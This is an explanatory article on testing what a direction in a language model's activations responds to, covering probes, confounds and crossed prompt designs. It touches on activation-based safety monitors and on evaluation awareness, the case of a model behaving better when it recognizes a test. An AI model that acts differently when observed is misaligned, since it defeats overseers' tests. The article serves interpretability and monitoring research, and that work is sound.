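# Controlled prompt tests of what a direction in a language model responds to

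## Directions in a language model and what it means to test one

A controlled prompt test is an experiment on the internal activity of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers find patterns in those numbers and give them names such as "afraid", "deception" or "reasoning". Each name is a claim about what makes the pattern appear. To test that claim against other explanations, a researcher writes prompts for which the explanations predict different activity, then runs the model to see which prediction is correct.

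These names have begun to matter outside the laboratory. Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, shifted its focus toward work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's words may miss problems. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text offer an alternative. They already feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. If a pattern named "deception"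 really appears whenever a text mentions a courtroom, a monitor built on it will flag harmless legal text and may miss actual deception.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, lays out what happens in each one. A part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, so that (leaving out a rescaling step) the vector h at one position changes like this:

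h′ = h + attention(the text so far)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The result goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation is a vector of a few hundred numbers in a very small model and many thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

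A token's activation can reflect that token and any text before it, but not the text after it, because attention only runs backwards. Each token also has a separate activation at every layer, and these can carry different information. A statement about "the activation" for a prompt therefore needs to specify the layer and the token.

A direction is a fixed vector with as many numbers as an activation. Most work on directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models store human-interpretable concepts along such vectors, so that an activation lying further along the vector holds more of the concept. To see how far along it lies, a researcher multiplies the activation h and the direction v number by number and adds up the products. This is the dot product, and it gives the reading:

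reading = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Suppose activations had only three numbers and the direction were v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. For the activation (2, 1, 2), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.0. For (2, 1, −7) it is also 2.0, because the direction's third number is zero, so the activation's third number doesn't affect the reading.

Some researchers instead use the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it always falls between −1 and 1. The activation (2, 1, 2) has length 3, so its cosine with v is 2.0 / 3, or about 0.67. Doubling the activation to (4, 2, 4) doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine. The activation (2, 1, −7) has the same dot product with v as (2, 1, 2), but its cosine is only 0.27 because more of its length lies in other directions. A cosine can therefore fall even when the part of the activation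 along v stays the same, so researchers who report a "weaker" reading should specify which of the two measures they used.

Readings become informative when a researcher compares them across prompts, because neither measure has a natural zero point for a concept. A reading of 2.0 on an "afraid" direction does not mean "somewhat afraid", since ordinary text might average 1.9 or 5.

### Where directions come from

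The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the difference would be (3, 4, 0), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction v used above. Akar built an "answer in German" direction this way, from pairs of texts that had the same question and response, one in German and one in English.

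Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a larger version of the recipe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over every token from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for that emotion. From each average they subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts. They found the directions along which those activations varied most, took enough of them to account for half the variance, and removed these from the emotion vectors. They think some confounds probably remain,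 meaning properties that accompany an emotion in the stories without being part of it.

A second source of directions is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from an activation. It computes w · h + b, where w is a vector and b is a single number, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels as well as possible, and the resulting w is a direction. In a method called Inference-Time Intervention, which Akar summarizes, researchers record the separate components of attention, called heads, while a model processes true and false answers to questions. They train one probe per head and keep the heads whose probes predict truth best. Probes add almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published designs for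 production-ready probes in January 2026.

A probe that predicts its label well shows that a linear classifier can recover the label from the activation, but it doesn't show what information the classifier uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. The same is true of a difference of means, which reflects everything that differs on average between the two groups of texts.

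Both recipes need someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without that choice. Its starting point is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have numbers, so that the features overlap. An SAE tries to pull them apart. One half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list f, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimizes

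‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term sums the sizes of the entries in f, which penalizes the autoencoder for using many of them at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a trained SAE, only a few entries are active for each token. Each entry corresponds to a feature with its own direction, and the entry's value is the feature's reading.

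SAEs produce so many features that some will match almost any concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, examined an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and took the 512 most active ones on movie reviews labeled positive or negative. For each feature he generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable that correlates with the other features as the original does but has no link of its own to the labels. He kept a feature only if it helped predict the labels clearly more than its knockoff did. He set the threshold so that, on average, at most a tenth of the selected features should be false finds, and 129 of the 512 passed. A feature can also fail because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlation is too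 strong. Passing also doesn't show which concept a feature represents, since a feature for the word "boring" would help predict whether a review is positive too.

### Where the names come from

When researchers find a direction using a difference of means or a probe, they name it after the label they started with. For example, they call the vector from stories about fear the "afraid" vector. The name describes how they made the direction, not necessarily what it responds to in new text.

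An SAE feature has no label at first. Researchers usually choose one by running the model over a large collection of text, pulling out the passages with the highest readings, and looking for what they share. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same method to check their emotion vectors and found that the top passages illustrated the right emotions. They also computed which output tokens each vector makes more likely, which for "desperate" included "urgent" and "bankrupt". This kind of evidence takes little effort to gather, but people can easily overrate it. The top passages don't show what produces middling readings. If most passages about fear in the collection are also about danger, "fear" and "danger" will both fit as labels. And someone who already expects "afraid" will find it in many passages.

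People cannot inspect millions of features by hand, so language models now do much of the work of describing them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which one model writes a description of each feature and automatic tests score it. A good score shows that the description fits the texts in the test, but other descriptions may fit those texts equally well.

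The newest tools work directly from the activation. *LatentQA* introduced a way to train a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers by training two copies of the model under study. The first writes a short text about an activation, the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards texts that allow a close rebuild. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The tool describes one activation at a time, but the researchers also used it to produce a direction. They edited a description (changing "rabbit" to "mouse", for instance), rebuilt an activation from each version, and subtracted one activation from the other.

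This training does not directly make the texts true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation actually encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly, and the quality of the rebuild has to serve as a proxy for accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the explanations generally get themes right but often get specifics wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. More training does not fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued under the standard recipe, the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also contained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*,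 reduced the number of false claims with several extensions, though they also found that long training hurt some of the abilities they measured.

So every one of these names is a hypothesis, including those written in fluent English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated their explanations as hypotheses too. The explanations sometimes indicated that Claude thought a conversation was a test, even when Claude hadn't written so. The researchers couldn't check this directly, so they built inputs that a model should find more or less test-like and counted how often the explanations mentioned testing. The explanations mentioned it more often on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

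### The test as a procedure

The same approach works for a single direction. Suppose a researcher has a direction named "afraid" and wants to know whether the name is right. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis precise enough for a test to disprove, in this case that the reading rises when the speaker in the prompt has reason to be afraid. The researcher then lists what else could produce high readings on the texts seen so far. Frightening stories contain words like "knife" and "scream", so the direction might track danger words. They also describe unpleasant events, so it might track bad events of any kind.

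The next step is to choose prompts for which the hypotheses predict different readings. A story about a man with a knife chasing a screaming child is useless because all three predict a high reading. The invented prompts below are more useful.

| Prompt | Prediction if it tracks fear | Prediction if it tracks danger words | Prediction if it tracks bad events |
|---|---|---|---|
| I live alone and I just heard the back door open. | high | low | high |
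| When does the museum's show of knives and poisons open? | low | high | low |
| The job I wanted went to someone else. | low | low | high |
| How long should I boil an egg? | low | low | low |

The researcher fixes the layer and the token before measuring anything. A model with 40 layers and a prompt of 25 tokens offer 1,000 readings, and a search through all of them will probably find one that fits the favored hypothesis. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. For their tests on user prompts, they used the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model begins its reply. This is a sensible choice because the colon comes after the whole prompt, so the activation there can reflect all of it. The colon is also the same token in every prompt, so differences between readings can't come from the token itself.

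The researcher then runs the prompts and compares the pattern of readings with the columns of the table. The differences between rows matter because, as explained earlier, a single reading has no scale. Each row also needs many prompts, because any single sentence has quirks. If the first row reads high and the rest low, danger words and bad events are poor explanations, and fear remains a possible one. But the first prompt is also the only urgent one, so a direction that tracks urgency would give the same result. The test can only rule out explanations that someone thought to include, so the researcher needs another row that is urgent but not frightening, perhaps someone asking for the nearest cash machine while a taxi waits.

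Even a prompt test that rules out every alternative explanation shows only what a direction responds to, not whether the model uses it. For example, high readings of the "afraid" direction on frightening stories show a correlation, and a rise in the reading when a researcher makes a prompt more frightening shows a response. Neither result settles whether the model uses the direction in composing its answer. Testing that requires an intervention inside the model, either adding the direction to the activations (steering) or removing it (ablation) while the model runs.

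## Why a direction can fit its data and still mean something else

The danger words in frightening stories are an example of a confound. A confound is a property that accompanies the target concept in the data but isn't part of it, and that could produce the readings by itself.

Researchers usually score a direction on held-out texts, which they set aside before computing it. This guards against a direction that fits quirks of individual texts, but it can't expose a confound. The held-out texts come from the same source as the rest, so the confound appears with the concept there too, and a direction that tracks either one scores high.

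In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish collections of harmful prompts from collections of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. This suggests that the probes had largely learned the phrasing used in the harmful collections.

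Some of the probes did far worse than guessing on new data. The researchers trained one set using prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset as harmful examples and everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset as harmless ones. These probes caught at most 7.5 percent of the harmful prompts in a third dataset, HarmBench. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands, so the probes may have sorted prompts by sentence type.

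Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to detect it. That may be right, but the researchers asked about the original prompts and not the rewritten ones, so the models could have relied on the same cues as the probes.

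### A toy model of the problem

A small calculation shows where the confound enters. Suppose that every activation has the form

h = c·u + k·w + noise

Here c is 1 if the text has the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and k is defined the same way for the confound. The concept moves the activation along u, and the confound moves it along w. Both vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so u · w = 0. The noise averages to zero and is unrelated to c and k.

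Among texts with the concept, c is always 1, and k is 1 in some share of them, written P(k=1 given c=1). The average activation is therefore u + P(k=1 given c=1)·w. Among texts without the concept, it is P(k=1 given c=0)·w. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction v:

v = u + δw, where δ = P(k=1 given c=1) − P(k=1 given c=0)

The number δ measures how unevenly the data spread the confound over the two groups. It is 0 when the confound is equally common in both, and 1 when every text with the concept has the confound and no other text does. Projecting an activation onto v gives a reading of c + δk, plus noise:

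| Text contains | Reading if δ = 1 | Reading if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| concept and confound | 2 | 1.8 |
| concept only | 1 | 1 |
| confound only | 1 | 0.8 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

When δ = 1, the data contain only the first and last kinds of text. Their readings are 2 and 0, so a cutoff of 1 separates them perfectly unless the noise is large. But a new text with only the confound has a reading of 1, the same as a text with only the concept. A direction can therefore separate the original data perfectly without distinguishing the concept from the confound.

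A value of 0.8 arises if, for example, 90 percent of the texts with the concept have the confound and 10 percent of the others do. The group averages are 1.72 and 0.08, and the cutoff halfway between them is 0.9. Texts with both properties or neither lie 0.9 away from this cutoff, but texts with only one lie 0.1 away. If the noise in the readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, overall accuracy is about 96 percent, but the direction wrongly flags 37 percent of the texts that have only the confound.

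The model so far understates the problem by assuming that concept and confound move the activation equally far. Suppose the confound moves it twice as far, by 2w, and the data are the same as before. The direction becomes u + 1.6w, a text with only the confound reads 3.2, and a text with only the concept reads 1. The halfway cutoff is now 2.1, so, leaving noise aside, the direction in effect detects the confound and gets every text with just one of the two properties wrong. It still scores 90 percent because the concept and the confound agree in 90 percent of the texts.

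Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of u + δw more precise. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found this pattern in directions meant to represent whether a model is being tested. The estimates were stable when the wording stayed the same, with a cosine of 0.9995 between directions from separate halves of the questions, but directions from different wordings of the same contrast had a cosine of only 0.37.

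### When the concept and the confound overlap

Balanced data, in which the confound is equally common in both groups, make δ zero and leave v = u. That solves the problem only if u and w are perpendicular. Suppose instead that u · w = 0.5, which means an angle of 60 degrees. The difference of means is still exactly u, but the reading is now

h · u = c + 0.5k

A text with only the confound therefore scores 0.5, half the score of a text with only the concept. Balancing the data cannot remove this effect, because it comes from how the model arranges the two directions.

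A trained probe can avoid responding to a confound. If the concept moves the activation along a unit vector u, the confound moves it along a unit vector w, and u · w = 0.5, then the direction d = u − 0.5w responds to the concept and ignores the confound, because d · u = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and d · w = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. When the noise is small, a probe trained on balanced data ends up close to d. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) analyze a more general version of this model in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They call the direction along which a concept moves the activation the "pattern", and the direction from which a classifier can best detect the concept the "filter". A difference of means on balanced data recovers the pattern, while a probe rotates away from it to cancel interference. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same difference between pattern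 and filter in simulated two-dimensional activations.

So a difference of means and a probe can come from the same texts, have the same name and still disagree about a new prompt, even when both are computed correctly. The distinction also applies to SAE features. According to Fel and colleagues, the encoder acts as a filter and the decoder as a pattern, which makes the encoder the better choice for detecting a concept. However, a probe can learn to cancel a confound only if its training data sometimes contains the confound without the concept. If δ = 1, the probe cannot learn which part of the signal to ignore.

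### The usual confounds

The toy model has one confound, but a real contrast set usually has several. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sides. The invented pairs below show how each could confound a search for a "harmful request" direction.

| Confound | Prompt with the label "harmful" | Prompt with the label "harmless" | What the direction might track |
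|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Explain step by step how I can read my neighbor's email without her ever finding out. | Name a fruit. | long prompts |
| Syntax | How do I pick my neighbor's lock? | Write a poem about spring. | questions |
| Shared words | How do I kill my neighbor's dog? | How do I wash my neighbor's dog? | the word "kill" |
| Answer format | Is it harmful to forge a check? Yes | Is it harmful to sign a check? No | the word "Yes" |
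| Task framing | You are a thief in a crime novel. Explain how you steal a car. | Explain how a car engine works. | role-play |

The harmfulness probes described at the start of this section responded to words that harmful and harmless prompts share. They wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The format of the prompts can strongly affect the direction computed from them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions for 36 behaviors in the chat model Llama 2 7B, using seven prompt formats for each. Some formats ended with an answer such as "A" or "Yes", and others stopped just before it. Some also included instructions or worked examples. For the same behavior, directions from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Braun suggests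 this is partly because producing an answer requires a different computation from producing the word after it. Directions from all seven formats steered the model about equally well on average, so they probably share something relevant to the behavior.

Researchers can remove many of these differences when they write the prompts. The *AutoLexSteer* pipeline, for example, builds a direction from "treasury" to "bank" by asking a model to guess a word from clues. Both prompts include "money" and "finance", while one adds "teller" and "account" and the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". Automatic filters discard a pair of prompts if a clue gives the answer away or if the two lists of clues differ in length by more than two tokens. About 130 of the 500 candidate pairs for each pair of words pass these and other filters. The remaining prompts still contain some different clues, because the same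 clues would lead to the same answer, so the direction could partly reflect clues such as "teller".

### How much wording alone can predict

Before concluding that a direction represents a concept, researchers can use a surface-only baseline to measure how well wording alone predicts the labels, without a language model. The baseline is typically a simple classifier based only on which words, or short sequences of words or letters, occur in each text. If it scores as high as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the direction represents anything beyond wording.

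On the harmful and ordinary prompts of Wang, Wei and colleagues, such a classifier was 84 to 100 percent accurate. Noël ran the same check on two test sets, one for detecting whether a model is being tested and one for detecting harmful requests. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Word counts alone reached 0.993 on both sets, and length alone reached 0.595 on the first and 0.799 on the second. In the first set, the word "choice" pointed to one class and "write" to the other, because one class consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests.

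Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the baseline into a scale. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, such as its wording. The ceiling is the score that it could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and Garg reports the share of it that a probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One published probe predicts the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama 2 70B. It explains 91 percent of the variance, but the spelling of the names alone explains 61 percent. The probe therefore explains (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77 percent, of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. It does find information beyond the spelling, but the raw score overstates how much. For places within New York City, spelling alone explains 33 percent of the variance, and the published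 probes explain 22 percent for the 7B model and 36 percent for the 70B model. Those scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

Garg's results on truth are more favorable to the probes. On nine of eleven published datasets of true and false statements, wording predicts the label with an accuracy between 0.45 and 0.65, where chance is about 0.5. The exceptions are two sets of number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than", where the accuracy is 0.99 and 0.97. In these sets, the first number can suggest the label, since a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is probably true.

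The most informative comparison is to train on one dataset and test on another. A wording classifier trained on the two sets of number comparisons scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes, trained on the same statements, scored 0.97. The gap was about as large on negated translations. Those probes had therefore picked up something other than the wording of number comparisons. But when the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier scored 0.00, because the cues that had indicated truth now indicated falsehood. The 13B model's probe scored 0.07, so it had probably learned much the same cues. The 70B model's probe scored 0.55, which is close to guessing.

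A high floor, meaning a high score from a simple classifier trained on the same texts, doesn't refute a probe. Garg found floors of 0.92 to 0.98 for probes that read a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a conversation, about as high as the probes' own scores. But the models that generated those conversations were playing users with a given trait, and their words revealed it, so the data can't settle whether the probes respond to the trait or only to those words. A low floor rules out only the cues that a simple classifier can learn from the training texts. The probe could still be tracking a confound that takes knowledge of the world to recognize, such as how familiar a claim is.

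An earlier form of the idea tests the probe instead of the text. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represent. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that gave each word a random label wherever it appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real task, but it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well, scoring 92.8 percent on the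 control task, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because the control task doesn't resemble language. The task gives each word a single label, so memorization is the best strategy, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn the random labels. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 percent on a control task, even though other experiments in the paper indicated that this probe learns little by itself.

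A difference of means has no training step that could memorize labels, so Noël adapted the control. He randomly swapped the two sides within the prompt pairs used to compute a published set of directions, then scored the new directions in the usual way. These contained no information about the concept but reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, partly because the scoring method picks the best of several dozen layers and counts separation whichever class scores higher. When the classes in a test set differ in format, a meaningless direction will often separate them in at least one layer.

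### Turning confounds into predictions that differ

Baselines show that a confound could explain a score. To find out whether it does, a researcher needs two kinds of prompt for each confound on the list, one with the confound but not the concept and one with the concept but not the confound. In the toy model with perpendicular directions, a pure concept direction reads 0 on the first kind and 1 on the second, while a pure confound direction reads 1 and 0. The mixture with δ = 0.8 reads 0.8 and 1, and the ratio of these readings gives the confound's weight in the mixture relative to the concept's.

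The confound has to be specific enough for someone to add or remove it. "Style" predicts nothing until the researcher spells out what it means, for example that the prompt is a question. For the harmfulness pairs above, the separating prompts are then easy to write:

- **Length:** a long, harmless request, such as a detailed order for a birthday cake, and a short harmful one.
- **Syntax:** "How do I prune a rose bush?" and "Write an email that tricks my aunt into sending me her password."
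- **Shared words:** "How do I kill a Python process?" and a request to poison a dog that never uses an alarming word.
- **Answer format:** the reverse question, "Is it safe to forge a check? No", so that "No" now accompanies harm.
- **Task framing:** a baker in a novel who explains how to make bread, and a plain request for help with stealing a car.

Sometimes every edit that removes a property from a prompt also removes the concept. The property is then probably part of the concept, and the researcher should reconsider what the direction's name is supposed to mean.

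In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict what a user's query requires, such as whether the answer depends on outside information. They tested the probes on 220 prompts of this kind, written so that the wording suggests the wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that the answer requires looking up live inventory, but the prompt already contains the requested number. On these prompts, probes on four open models got all three labels right 20 to 24 percentage points more often than the best text-only classifier. Simple wording cues therefore can't account for everything the probes had learned.

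A separating prompt is most useful when it changes only the property in question. The rephrased prompts that restored the harmfulness probes' accuracy changed the sentence structure, but also the words and probably the length. Any of these changes could have caused the recovery, and finding out which one did would require making them one at a time.

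## Matched prompts that vary one or two factors at a time

A matched pair is two prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the property under test. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, generated large numbers of them from templates to compare methods of finding directions for grammar. One pair is:

- The author near the senators …
- The authors near the senators …

One prompt should continue with "is" and the other with "are". Suppose a direction named "plural subject" has a higher reading on the second prompt. The prompts share their topic, word order, number of words and the plural noun "senators", so none of these can explain the difference. The same is true of anything else they share, so the researcher doesn't have to list every shared feature.

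A matched pair rules out only the factors that are the same in both prompts. Arora and colleagues adapted their sentences from SyntaxGym, an older collection in which "author" appears with "senators" but "authors" appears with "senator". The nearby noun is a distractor, so its number is always the opposite of the subject's. That pair would be an ambiguous test of a "plural subject" direction, because a direction for "singular noun just before the verb" would also give a higher reading on the second prompt. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same nearby noun in both prompts.

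### What else one changed word changes

Changing a single word in a prompt usually changes several properties. Wang and colleagues replaced "bomb" with "bread" in their prompts, which changed the topic along with the harm and produced the ungrammatical "How to make a bread". A swap can also replace a common word with a rare one. Models tend to split rare words into more tokens, so the prompt can get longer even if the number of words stays the same.

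Word frequency strongly affects the probability a model assigns to a sentence. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, using common, rare and very rare words. The log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences was 2.58 lower on average with the rarest words than with the most common ones, but the models' accuracy at giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower. Rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair, so most of the effect canceled. If a pair contrasted a common word with a rare one, the effect would not cancel, and a direction that tracks how surprising a text is could be mistaken for one that tracks the target concept.

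Some pairs avoid differences in length and word frequency by using the same words in a different order. For example, "A supergirl imagines some widower deceives himself" is grammatical, and "Some widower imagines a supergirl deceives himself" is not. Few concepts can be tested this way. The usual alternative is to write many pairs with different words and average the differences in reading. For example, if each pair contrasts a harmful prompt with a harmless one, the harmful word will be rarer in some pairs and more common in others, so frequency roughly averages out. But if the harmful prompt has the more alarming vocabulary in every pair, averaging won't remove that confound.

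Researchers often ask a language model to write one half of each pair, which can introduce a confound. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. They added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of the first letter. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

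To fix this, they compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite and leave the original out. Both texts have then been through GPT-4o, and the false effect disappears. This works if GPT-4o makes the same unintended changes in both rewrites and those changes affect the score independently of the target property. Under the same assumptions, this comparison should also work for readings of a direction.

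### Crossing two factors

When a researcher already suspects a particular confound, a crossed design can measure its effect directly. It contains every combination of two or more properties, so with two properties there are four kinds of prompt, called cells. In this invented test of an "afraid" direction, one property is danger and the other is whether it concerns the speaker:

| Prompt | Danger | Concerns the speaker | Reading |
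|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger is following me home. | yes | yes | 3 |
| A stranger is following him home. | yes | no | 1 |
| A puppy is following me home. | no | yes | 1 |
| A puppy is following him home. | no | no | 1 |

Call the properties A and B, and write y₁₁ for the average reading when both are present, y₁₀ when only A is, y₀₁ when only B is, and y₀₀ when neither is. The main effect of a property is the change in reading when a researcher adds it, averaged over the two settings of the other property:

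main effect of A = ½[(y₁₁ − y₀₁) + (y₁₀ − y₀₀)]

main effect of B = ½[(y₁₁ − y₁₀) + (y₀₁ − y₀₀)]

The interaction measures how much the effect of A depends on B:

interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀)

Here both main effects are ½(2 + 0) = 1, and the interaction is 2 − 0 = 2. Danger raises the reading only when the speaker faces it, which is closer to what "afraid" should mean. The main effects alone might suggest that the direction responds a little to danger and a little to the word "me". The mixed direction in the earlier toy model, with readings of 1.8, 1, 0.8 and 0, has main effects of 1 for the concept and 0.8 for the confound, and no interaction. Because main effects alone are misleading when the interaction is large, it is safest to report all four cells.

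Omitting one combination of factors can leave the conclusion open. Wang and colleagues' harmfulness experiment tested three of the four combinations of harm and phrasing. One of their probes on Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly all the original harmful prompts, 79 percent of the harmless rewrites in the same phrasing, and 4 percent of those in new phrasing. Among harmless prompts, the original phrasing raised the rate by 75 percentage points. The experiment did not test harmful requests in new phrasing. If the probe flagged few of them, it would depend mostly on phrasing. If it flagged nearly all of them, either harm or the original phrasing would be enough to trigger it, and the claim that it had failed to learn harm would be wrong. Similar probes failed on HarmBench, which suggests that phrasing matters more, but they were trained on different data.

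### Is the model being tested, or does the prompt look like a quiz?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, safety tests will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use (deployment). Several groups have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in activations, often by comparing benchmark questions with real requests to chatbots. But benchmark questions also tend to have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options.

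Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a crossed design:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset | chat requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

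The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the original chat requests, which is the usual contrast in this research. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and chat requests 113, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled an equal number of chat requests in each range. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, then rewrote the chat requests as knowledge, science or math questions where that made sense.

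These are the percentages of prompts that the probes called "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue openings | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewritten chat requests | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Original chat requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the standard probe, the effects are:

format: ½[(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] ≈ 96.7 points

context: ½[(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 2.2 points

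The interaction is 4.3 points. On these figures, the standard probe responds almost entirely to format. Probes at the other layers gave nearly the same result, classifying 94.3 to 94.6 percent of the rewritten requests as "evaluation".

Devbunova also had DeepSeek rewrite the chat requests in a formal, academic tone without turning them into benchmark questions. The probe classified about 0 percent of these as "evaluation", so neither a formal tone nor rewriting by DeepSeek is enough to explain the result. When DeepSeek changed both tone and format, the rate was 88 to 91 percent. These versions form a second crossed design, of tone and format, with every prompt based on a real chat request. Benchmark format raises the rate by around 90 points in either tone. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on comparing texts from different datasets.

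In an early version of the rewrites, DeepSeek sometimes included an answer with the question, for example in a filled-in "Answer:" field. With those answers, the probe classified 55–70 percent of the rewritten requests as "evaluation". After Devbunova removed them, the rate rose to 94–95 percent. The answers had reduced the measured effect of format, perhaps because an answer at the end of a prompt changes which token the probe reads.

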